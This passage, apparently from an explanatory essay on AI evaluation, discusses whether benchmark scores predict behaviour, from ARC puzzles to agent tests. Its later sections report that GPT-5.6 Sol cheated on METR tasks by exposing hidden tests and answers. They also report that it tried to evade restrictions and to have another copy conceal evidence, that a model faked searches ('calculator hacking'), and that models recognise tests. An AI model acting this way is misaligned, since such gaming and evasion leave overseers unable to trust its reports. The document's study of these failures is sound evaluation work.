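The gap probably overstates the harm from unintended rules, because o3 may have used them mainly on hard puzzles. In the puzzles about which shape is at the bottom of a stack, 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended across the three models, and accuracy was among the lowest. Even so, an unintended rule that fits the demonstrations is unreliable on new inputs.

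An incorrect rule can produce the right grid simply because a puzzle has few plausible answers. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line along the top or a line down the right side, so any rule that picks one of the two would be right about half the time.

The researchers also ran a small experiment on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with ten symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. It also fell on ARC-AGI-2, by 6 and 10 points.

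Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC puzzles had adapted the model too closely to the digits, and that it may have used numerical shortcuts. That fits Gemini's tie-breaking rule. But strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read accurately, which would lower its score whatever rule it followed. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they didn't analyze the rules in it.

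### Right rules behind wrong answers

When the researchers gave the models pictures instead of digits, their accuracy fell sharply. o3 got 5.6% of the tasks right without tools and 29.2% with them. With tools, Claude got 6.9% and Gemini got 5.8%.

The rules the models stated were much better than the grids they produced. With pictures and tools, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks, Gemini on 23.5% and Claude on 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or placed an object one cell off. Raters found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

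Accuracy thus overstated the models' competence on digits and understated it on pictures. Gemini scored 5.8% on pictures, but it found four times as many rules as it managed to carry out. The low score still accurately measures performance for a user who sends photographs and needs correct grids.

### When does passing an exam show understanding?

People also misunderstand things, yet teachers trust short exams. An examiner can trust a driving test because of what we already know about human drivers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea as a condition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

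Let X be every statement that bears on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function f that gives each item in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions with this property:

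if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept can get all the keystone questions right.

The shop's policy lets customers return goods within 30 days of purchase. Suppose new clerks misunderstand it in only two ways. Some think the limit is 14 days, and others count from delivery. A model misunderstands the policy in a way no clerk would, and refuses any claim that mentions a gift.

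| Claim | Correct | Clerk who thinks 14 days | Clerk who counts from delivery | Model that refuses gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 20 days ago, delivered 13 days ago | Refund | No refund | Refund | Refund |
| Bought 35 days ago, delivered 28 days ago | No refund | No refund | Refund | No refund |
| A gift, bought 20 days ago, delivered 13 days ago | Refund | No refund | Refund | No refund |

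The first two claims form a keystone set for clerks. Every clerk who misunderstands the policy gets one of them wrong, so a clerk who gets both right understands it. The model gets both right without understanding the policy. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the lack of real ones.

If F_h and F_l are the sets of interpretations that people and models can have, the exam is valid for models when F_l = F_h. It's also valid under the weaker condition that models have no misunderstandings that people lack. Even that condition isn't necessary, because an exam written for people might happen to catch mistakes that only models make, though nobody can assume that it will.

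Even if a model solves problems by a rule its testers did not intend, its score on a random sample of exam questions still predicts its score on other questions from the same source. But the score may not predict whether the model can do the other things that a person with that score could do.

### Correct definitions and faulty use

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to complete a poem, it supplied a word that broke the scheme. It then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

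The failure rates reported for the three tasks are not all on the same scale. For deciding whether something was an example of the concept, the reported rate is 0.55. Guessing would be wrong half the time on such questions, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing equal 1. The models were therefore wrong on about 27.5% of the questions. The rates for writing an example and for editing one were both 0.40 and were not doubled, so the models failed each of those tasks 40% of the time.

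These rates are high if people who can recite the definition do much better, which the researchers didn't measure. They give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, and some are convincing. But many students who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one. Some of the psychology questions also asked whether posts on an internet forum showed a particular bias, and the right answer to those depends on expert judgement.

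A definition alone may be too weak a test. When the researchers also required correct classifications, models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions without a mistake. But ten correct answers in a row is a severe standard. A model that is right 95% of the time would meet it only 60% of the time, and one that is right 72.5% of the time would meet it only 4% of the time. The added classification questions may therefore have been more informative than this measure suggests.

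In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, did so in about 2%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and they differ so much that the study's averages may not apply to the models of 2026.

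### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought the idea to ARC puzzles and to newer models. If a person has worked out that the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, that person should be able to do more with it than solve one test grid. The researchers asked for five other things, each in a fresh conversation that began with the same demonstrations:

- Definition: write a program that applies the rule to any grid of this kind.
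- Classification: look at five pairs of grids and decide which of them follow the rule. All five decisions must be right.
- Generation: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
- Inversion: given only an output, find an input that would produce it, for instance by adding an object above and another below.

Five models each made two attempts at each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and each of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand. Programs that apply each puzzle's official rule marked the answers. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. "Product" is the rate at which a model would pass all five uses if its results on them were independent.

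| Model | Standard test | All five uses | Product | Hardest single use | New puzzles, standard test | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 75.9 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 73.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 42.4 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 63.5 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

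Scores on all five uses are lower than on the standard test by between 25 points (Kimi) and 52 points (MiniMax). The models' ranking also changes. Kimi comes last on the standard test but matches Claude on the five uses. Gemini and Claude are almost level on the standard test but 21 points apart on the five uses.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Requiring a model to succeed five times instead of once lowers its score. A model that independently passes each use 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). GPT-5.4 passed the standard test 84% of the time and all five uses 47% of the time, so its drop is no larger than we would expect from five independent tests, each as easy as the standard one.

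The researchers answer that every model scored 7 to 18 points above its product, so passing one use is correlated with passing the others. That is true, but it suggests a smaller problem, and a model with no lasting grasp of any rule could show the same pattern simply because some puzzles are easy for every use and others are hard for every use.

It is better to compare these scores with those of a model that understood the puzzles. If a model either had a puzzle's rule or lacked it, and could use any rule it had, it would pass or fail the same puzzles on every use. Its score for passing all five uses would then be close to its score on the hardest use, which for GPT-5.4 is about 74%. GPT-5.4 actually gets 47%, about a third of the way from the product of its five separate scores to 74%. Gemini is halfway between its own two figures, and Claude is a fifth of the way.

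Some of the shortfall is due to inconsistency. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in its first run and 188 in its second, but only 146 in both. It lost about a fifth of its first-run successes when the same test was repeated, so it will also lose some when the test changes.

To separate the effect of varied tests from the effect of more tests, the researchers compared two ways of running five more tests on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Testing each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for testing a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from one model and 20 puzzles, and without the generation task the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. Five repetitions of one test would have revealed most of what five different tests revealed here.

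### Models that wrote the right program and then broke its rule

The programs offer a more direct check. If a model has written a program that solves every grid in the puzzle, it has stated the rule exactly, and its other answers should follow that rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell stress that when another answer was wrong, the model's own program agreed with it only 21% of the time. But a correct program can't agree with a wrong answer, so a low figure is to be expected. The share of other answers that were wrong is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published counts. The table pools all five models and includes only puzzles for which the model's program solved every demonstration and the test grid.

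| Other use | Wrong on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Wrong on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one pair | 7% | 19% |
| Making up a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Finding an input | 10% | 30% |

Models that could write the program could usually do the rest on older puzzles, which their developers had probably used in training, but often could not on new ones. The figures for new puzzles come from only 128 programs.

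Many of those 128 programs were also wrong in ways that one test grid missed. Only 67 passed when the researchers ran them on further grids made to the same rule. Claude wrote about 60 programs that solved all the grids it was given and the standard test, and 25 of them passed the fuller check. Some of the failed programs may have contained small bugs, but most ran normally and produced wrong grids.

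In some cases a model seems to have consistently applied a rule its testers did not intend. When GPT-5.4 gave a wrong answer to an inversion task on the older puzzles, its program's answer matched the wrong one 65% of the time. The program had solved every grid in the puzzle, so in those cases the model had probably found a different rule that fitted all the grids and used it for the inversion task too.

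The headline scores of 1% to 8% on the new puzzles are harder to interpret. The standard scores also fell sharply, from 84% to 31% for GPT-5.4, and the new puzzles may be more difficult. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one colleague could solve it. They guess that the set lies between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but they didn't measure how many people solve it or how quickly. They also ran most models with little reasoning. Claude's score on all five uses of the older puzzles fell from 38% to 22% without its reasoning budget, so newer models and models with larger budgets might well score higher. The study included neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra.

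### When is an unintended rule good enough?

A few demonstrations always fit more than one rule, so it can seem unfair to mark a model down for finding one its testers didn't intend. Beger and colleagues don't count such rules as incorrect. In science, an unfamiliar pattern may be what people want from a model, and Beger and colleagues give the example of finding new patterns in protein sequences.

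Testers don't always agree on a puzzle's rule. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and its position decides the row's new colour. One published program that makes further examples keeps the grids three cells wide. Another makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the cell that differs from the rest. Both rules fit the demonstrations. When the researchers tested the models' programs on the broader family of examples, only about 3% passed. They attribute the low pass rate to the examples, because no solver could have guessed the wider rule.

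The same doubt applies to the classification task. On the new puzzles, models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong outputs that people had made, a far higher share than for most computer-corrupted outputs. This may be only because people's mistakes are subtle. But a person who gets a puzzle wrong has often followed another sensible rule, and a model that accepts the result may be applying the same rule.

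Whether the unintended rule matters for later inputs depends on q, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the intended rule. If the intended rule is always right, the unintended one is right on 1 − q of the inputs, and it makes no mistakes on a test of n independent items with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, a test of 100 items has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. That hardly matters as long as q stays at 1%, because the model will be right 99% of the time.

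An unintended rule can start to fail when q changes. The shop might give longer warranties on electrical goods, whose order numbers have always begun with a 7. A model could learn to use the order number instead of the product, much as Gemini used the colour numbers. It would be right for years, until the shop bought new ordering software that numbered orders at random. The model would then start refusing valid claims, although neither the customers nor the policy had changed. The model's old test score was accurate, but it did not show that the rule depended on the numbering.

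More tests of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the unintended rule. In one puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape as the one with the lowest density, meaning the share of the box around it that its visible cells fill. A covered shape usually has a lower density because some of its cells are hidden. If a solid rectangle hides 6 of the 20 cells of a larger one, the bottom rectangle has a density of 70% and the top one 100%, so the rule gives the right answer. If a five-cell cross lies on top instead, the bottom rectangle has a density of 75% and the cross only 56%, so the rule gives the wrong answer. Claude's rule fitted every demonstration, and Beger and colleagues report that it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids.

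## Does answering new prompts well mean acting well in new situations?

If the shop's model only answers, a clerk reads "refund due" before any money moves and may catch a mistake. If it has a payment tool, nobody checks first. Researchers call a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions an agent, and an agent needs more than good answers:

- It takes many steps. The shop's model might look up an order, check the date, write to the customer and then pay, and a mistake in the lookup affects everything that follows.
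- Its steps have consequences. A clerk can strike out a wrong sentence, but the shop may never recover a wrong payment.
- It pursues a goal across those steps, and that goal may differ from the one its developers had in mind.
- It has to stay within limits. Another customer's account might show when someone bought a kettle, but the model has no permission to open it.

### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

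Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a video game called CoinRun to show the difference between an agent's skill and its goal. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

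For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

To check whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, they also made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

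A score for skill would not have revealed this failure, because the agent did well on new levels with the coin in its usual place and still reached the end of the altered levels. Even counting coins can mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

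The agent had no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end, since both goals earned the same reward in training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This was a mistake only if the trainers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

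Small changes to the training removed much of the problem. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. These were small networks playing simple games, and a language model usually receives its goal in words, which makes the goal less ambiguous. But the shop could still create the same ambiguity if it rewards its model for closing complaints. If complaints in training always closed when the customer got a fair decision, the model may learn to close them by any means.

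### Robots in altered scenes

Researchers have run similar tests on robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many policies score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) claims that they do so largely by memorising which movements go with which training scenes, rather than by understanding the instructions.

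*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the tasks in seven ways, one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for OpenVLA, an openly available policy, and for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
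| Noise in the images | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| Overall | 15.6 | 69.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT's overall score of 69.6% is a poor estimate of its performance in any of these situations. A buyer who relied on it would underestimate how well the robot handles new wallpaper and greatly overestimate how well it handles a different starting position for the arm.

The score for reworded instructions also combines very different results. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on tasks that differ in the object to be moved, but only 53.2% of the time on tasks that share a scene and differ in the goal. In the second group, the robot can't tell what to do without the instruction. We would expect this gap if the policy relied on the scene wherever it could and made little use of the words.

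Memorisation is only one possible cause of the low scores. A robot may fail after the camera moves because it misjudges distances, which is a capability failure, or because it skilfully carries out the wrong task. A success rate counts both as failures, without distinguishing them.

Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded on 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the altered ones, including 96.2% of those in which the robot's starting position changed. The paper adds that its method alone doesn't solve the problem of changes in viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene. As with VQA-CP, the developers knew the kinds of change in advance.

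### Two scores for one model on one day

*ARC-AGI-3*, the interactive successor to the ARC grid puzzles, shows how much the software around a model affects how well it acts. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives the model's percentage scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

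| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the second harness at the lowest setting than with the first harness at the highest. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

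Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement is still very large but smaller than the coverage suggested.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. Someone comparing models from several companies needs the score from the Standard harness, while someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's own features learns more from the other score. If the shop's developers write software that discards the model's notes after each email, possibly neither score applies to the shop.

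Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can act well in new situations. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. But ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

The games also can't test whether a model respects limits, because they block forbidden moves. A payment tool, by contrast, will send money to anyone, whether or not the user has permitted it. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra told users that they could delegate tasks to the model with greater confidence. A high score on these games is evidence that the model has the skill to do those tasks, but not that it will stay within what users have permitted.

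### How should a tester score cheating?

A tester who gives an agent more freedom has to decide how to score a correct result that the agent reached by forbidden means. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 properly, passes 30 by cheating and fails 20. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 71% (50 out of 70) if the tester excludes the 30 cheated tasks.

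METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, met this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

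| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can get a passing result, including by cheating.

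The lowest figure is the most relevant to the shop, since a refund that breaks the rules is a failure even if the customer is happy. But the shop also needs to know how often the model cheats, which a time horizon doesn't measure. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how much a model cheats. The model might therefore cheat more or less in the shop than in the test.

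### Would the people responsible accept the work?

An action can also pass every automatic check and still not be good enough to use. Researchers can measure this in open-source software, where maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the shared program. Their decisions provide the outcome outside the test that criterion validity requires.

In March, METR (2026) compared such decisions with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real software problems. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The tests had passed 265 of these changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

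Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than those from the automatic tests. About half the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, so its standard error is almost 7 points, but an error of that size would move the adjusted gap by only about three or four points.

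Some rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, while others worked but were badly written. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 problems and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, yet maintainers would have merged hardly more of Opus 4's changes. They rejected many of its extra passing changes for poor quality.

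The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after getting comments. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests for one particular solution, and these can reject other solutions that work. To look for such cases, METR gave maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests. They found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems, too few to explain the gap.

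Maintainers' approval is also an imperfect measure. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 real changes submitted by agents and concluded that whether a change was merged doesn't, by itself, measure the agent's performance. A project may reject a change because of its own procedures, or merge one only after people have worked on it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster, and nine of them brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Customer satisfaction is a similarly imperfect measure for the shop, since customers can be satisfied with a refund that breaks the policy.

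### What if the model can tell that it is a test?

So far, the tests have measured how a model acts under test conditions. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may act differently in real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They then calculated how often the model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

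In a separate comparison, six models mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time. The writing style of the model in the record also affected the classification, and every model judged records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

The difference between tests and ordinary chat is much clearer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were recognizable by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

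These figures show whether a model can identify a test when asked. How often it mentions being tested without being asked depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 1.2% on tests for cheating, and none on tests of ability. In real conversations the rate was 0.018%. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

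Recognition biases a test only if it changes what the model does. Let r be the probability that the model takes a test for a test, and d the probability that it takes real use for a test. Let a be its rate of misconduct when it thinks it is in a test, and b its rate when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise the same, then

misconduct in use − misconduct in the test = (r − d) × (b − a).

Suppose the shop's model pays 1% of invalid claims when it takes them for a test and 10% when it doesn't. It recognises 90% of test claims and mistakes 5% of real claims for tests. It will pay 1.9% of invalid claims in the test and 9.55% in use. If the model paid invalid claims at the same rate whether or not it took them for a test, the test result would be accurate even if it recognised every test.

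Researchers have good evidence that r is often much larger than d, but the evidence on b − a is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites a study of open models in which such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has affected some alignment evaluation results.

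Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it has recognised that its actions in the test have no real consequences. A tester who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct the score by simply adding a safety margin. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

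### Tests that did forecast conduct

Some tests have predicted how a model would behave after release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misconduct, such as producing banned content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used these counts as forecasts and compared them with the new model's behavior after release.

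Across three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast that the rates would not change could also correlate strongly. Some kinds of misconduct are far more common than others in every model.

Predicting the direction of change is a stricter test. The rate of banned content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, made of difficult prompts that had caused misconduct before, was correct in seven, about what guessing would achieve. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that hard prompts can be a poor guide to how a model will behave on ordinary ones.

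The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. But it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was in predicting an action called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their method would have exposed it before the release, but they established this only afterwards.

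Actions are harder to simulate than answers because tools respond to the state of the outside world. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original session, the program's code, examples of past responses and read-only access to outside services.

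The conversations in these forecasts were a sample of ordinary use, and only the model was new, so the forecasts don't show that success on strange prompts predicts good conduct. The method can also miss rare disasters. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests of its ability. OpenAI reported related conduct from its own use of the model, including attempts to get around restrictions and to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. The tests thus exposed the same kind of fault that appeared in use, although METR gives no rates that would allow a closer comparison.

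METR found it reassuring that these faults were easy to detect, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous ones. A later model with far fewer visible faults would not automatically reassure METR, because it might have learned either to behave well or to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't determine which.

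## What would make a score better evidence about the next new input?

A test score is an average over many prompts, but the shop's model handles one email at a time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Someone who knew only that average would have to give every problem a 79.8% chance of success, though the true chance could be close to 100% for an easy problem and close to zero for a hard one.

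### What a perfect score leaves open

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the next case. Suppose the refund model handles 300 emails, picked independently at random, without a mistake. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 100 mistakes a month for a shop that receives 10,000 emails a month.

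When there are no failures, this bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring it down to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 emails without a mistake. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. Hoeffding's inequality works for any score, but it gives a bound of about 7% after 300 trials without a failure, so it is better to use the first formula in that case.

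The bound applies only to the average failure rate on emails like those in the sample. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's emails involve gift cards and the model gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no gift-card emails, and then the model could get a perfect score. The bound of 1% would be correct, because the overall failure rate is only 0.5%, but a customer who wrote about a gift card would always get the wrong decision.

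The shop could test 300 gift-card emails separately. But the next email might also come from Canada, concern a kettle and mention a neighbour, and the shop may have no past emails with all these features. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many groups with different failure rates, and the data don't determine which group to use. To forecast the result for a single email, the shop has to assume which features matter.

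### Fifty steps in a row

Small failure rates add up when a job has many steps. If a model succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 50-step job without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 95% of such jobs, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of the steps. The 300 clean trials in the earlier example were consistent with a 1% failure rate, so if each trial had tested a single step, the model could still fail on about 39% of 50-step jobs.

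Real steps are rarely independent. With an average failure rate of 1% per step, the share of jobs without an error could be anywhere from 50%, if no job had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few jobs. A model that repairs its mistakes would still get some of the jobs with errors right, while one that builds on a mistake, such as a wrong date, may make more. The shop can avoid guessing by testing whole jobs. After 300 complete refunds without a mistake, the 1% bound applies to the whole refund, however many steps it takes.

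In a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues discuss an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. The exercise is harder than a single addition but doesn't require more skill at arithmetic. A model that gets 98% of additions right would pass it only 82% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this effect amalgamation and warn that it makes models look less able than they are, so someone measuring an ability may want to exclude it. But if a customer's refund depends on ten additions, the shop needs the 82% figure, because a single error could make the refund wrong.

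### How designers justify their benchmarks

These calculations assume that the testers know what they are measuring and have sampled from the right population. Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark designers meet such conditions. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that did not seem to present a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 and kept 445 for review.

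The experts found that 78.2% of the articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but that count includes articles whose designers merely suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

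The most important figure for forecasts is that only 17.1% of the benchmarks randomly sampled any of their items. Hoeffding's margin and the bound for clean runs both require a random sample from a defined population. Designers who handpick their items, or take whatever data are available, can still calculate a margin of error, but it isn't clear which prompts it applies to.

These percentages are approximate because a single expert judged most of the articles. When two experts independently reviewed 46 of them, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

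Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, including what it excludes.
2. Measure nothing else. If a task needs background knowledge or a strict answer format, test those separately.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. Explain the limits of any data reused from older tests.
5. Check for contamination and keep some items secret.
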